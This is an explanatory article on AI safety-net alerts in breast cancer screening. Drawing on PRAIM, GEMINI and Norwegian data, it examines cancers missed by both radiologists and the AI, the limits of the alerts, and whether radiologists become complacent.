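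An advantage of having a different person review the alert, as in GEMINI, is that the new reviewer has no earlier judgment to defend and the original radiologists' judgments stay unchanged. But the new reviewer knows that the AI flagged the scan as suspicious, so the reading is not independent.

### Errors that never trigger an alert

The German safety net can catch a missed cancer but not a false alarm. Radiologists in PRAIM's AI group recalled 1,905 women whose scans the AI had classed as normal, and only 20 of them had cancer. An alert for possible false alarms could have led radiologists to reconsider the other 1,885 recalls, which were about 19% of the group's false alarms. It could also have led them not to recall some of the 20 women with cancer, so a screening programme has good reason to prefer alerts only for possible missed cancers.

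Shared errors are a more serious gap. If the radiologist and the AI both consider a cancer normal, no alert appears because they agree. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, measured this gap by running a later version of Vara's software on old Norwegian scans that radiologists had read without AI. Of the women scanned, 1,812 later had interval cancers. The table shows how many cancers the safety-net score would have flagged.

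| Share of scans flagged | Cancers that radiologists had found | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63.5% | 8.1% |
| 2% | 76.1% | 14.6% |
| 3% | 81.5% | 19.0% |
| 10% | 92.8% | 38.2% |

PRAIM's threshold of about 1.5% lies between the first two rows, so at least 85% of interval cancers would probably trigger no alert. Some alerts would add nothing, because for 51 of the 147 interval cancers in the top 1%, at least one radiologist had already sent the case to a consensus conference.

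The AI could not have caught all of these cancers, because some interval cancers aren't visible at screening. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only 20 to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram. Whatever the cause, the AI tends to miss the same cancers as the radiologists. With 2% of scans flagged, the formula for error correlation gives an r of about 0.53 among women with cancer, even though these radiologists had never seen the AI's output.

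The absence of an alert therefore offers little reassurance. In the Norwegian data, about 1.8 in 1,000 women whose screening found no cancer later had an interval cancer. Among those whose scans would not have triggered an alert at the 2% threshold, the rate was still about 1.6 in 1,000.

Studies without follow-up can't detect shared errors. Lehnen and colleagues found 115 cancers, of which the two radiologists missed 10 and the AI missed 13. No cancer appears in both groups, because a cancer that the radiologists and the AI all missed would not be in the data. The formula gives an r of about −0.11 for these figures, which would suggest that radiologists did slightly better where the AI failed, but the Norwegian result shows how misleading that could be.

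One way to find more of these cancers is to collect new evidence instead of asking someone to look at the same image again. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, an AI picked out women with normal mammograms whom it rated at high risk of breast cancer, and some of these women then had an MRI. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as high among women who had the MRI. An MRI can show a cancer that neither the radiologist nor the AI could see on the mammogram, but this approach still depends on the AI to pick the right women.

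### Whether a safety net makes reviewers relax

A radiologist who expects the software to catch mistakes has less reason to search carefully. The radiologist's first judgment could then get worse, even with no attempt to match the AI, and the stored record would no longer show how well the radiologist reads without expecting alerts.

The Norwegian figures give a rough idea of how much radiologists could relax before alerts did more harm than good. Of every 100 cancers, radiologists found 77 and missed 23. With 2% of scans flagged, alerts would appear for at most 3.4 of the 23, and for about 76% of any cancers that radiologists normally find but now overlook. If radiologists accepted every correct alert, they could at first overlook about 14 of the 77 before the programme missed more cancers than it would without alerts. If they accepted only half, the limit would be just under 3. The real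 limits are probably lower, because a relaxed radiologist is most likely to overlook subtle cancers, which the AI also finds harder to detect.

The higher detection rate in PRAIM is evidence that any relaxing by radiologists did not outweigh the benefits of the software, at least at first. Radiologists also seem to have taken the alerts seriously. They spent a median of 99 seconds on scans in the safety-net category, although these were also the most suspicious scans. In GEMINI, senior radiologists dismissed more than half of the AI's flags after looking at the women's earlier mammograms, and the study concluded that they were willing to overrule the AI. But a radiologist can be careful with alerts and still be careless in the first reading, so neither finding settles whether the alerts made first readings less careful.

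The evidence that a safety net makes reviewers complacent is indirect. PRAIM's radiologists found fewer cancers in scans tagged "normal", and people who checked statements in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues worked less when they could see that the AI was confident. In both studies, people saw a signal about the particular case before judging it, whereas reviewers with a safety net know only that an alert may follow their decision. PRAIM also took place while radiologists were still getting used to the software, and complacency may take longer to develop.

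PRAIM's data could test more directly whether the safety net makes radiologists less careful. Radiologists in the AI group initially judged 56% of scans with alert-level scores to be normal. In the control group, 3,140 scans scored that high but could not trigger an alert, and Eisemann and colleagues don't report how often radiologists called them normal. If the share was clearly lower among comparable radiologists, the safety net may have made people less careful. A programme that hasn't introduced alerts yet could get a cleaner answer by running the AI silently for a few months, then comparing first judgments on high-scoring scans before and after radiologists learn that the alerts are on.
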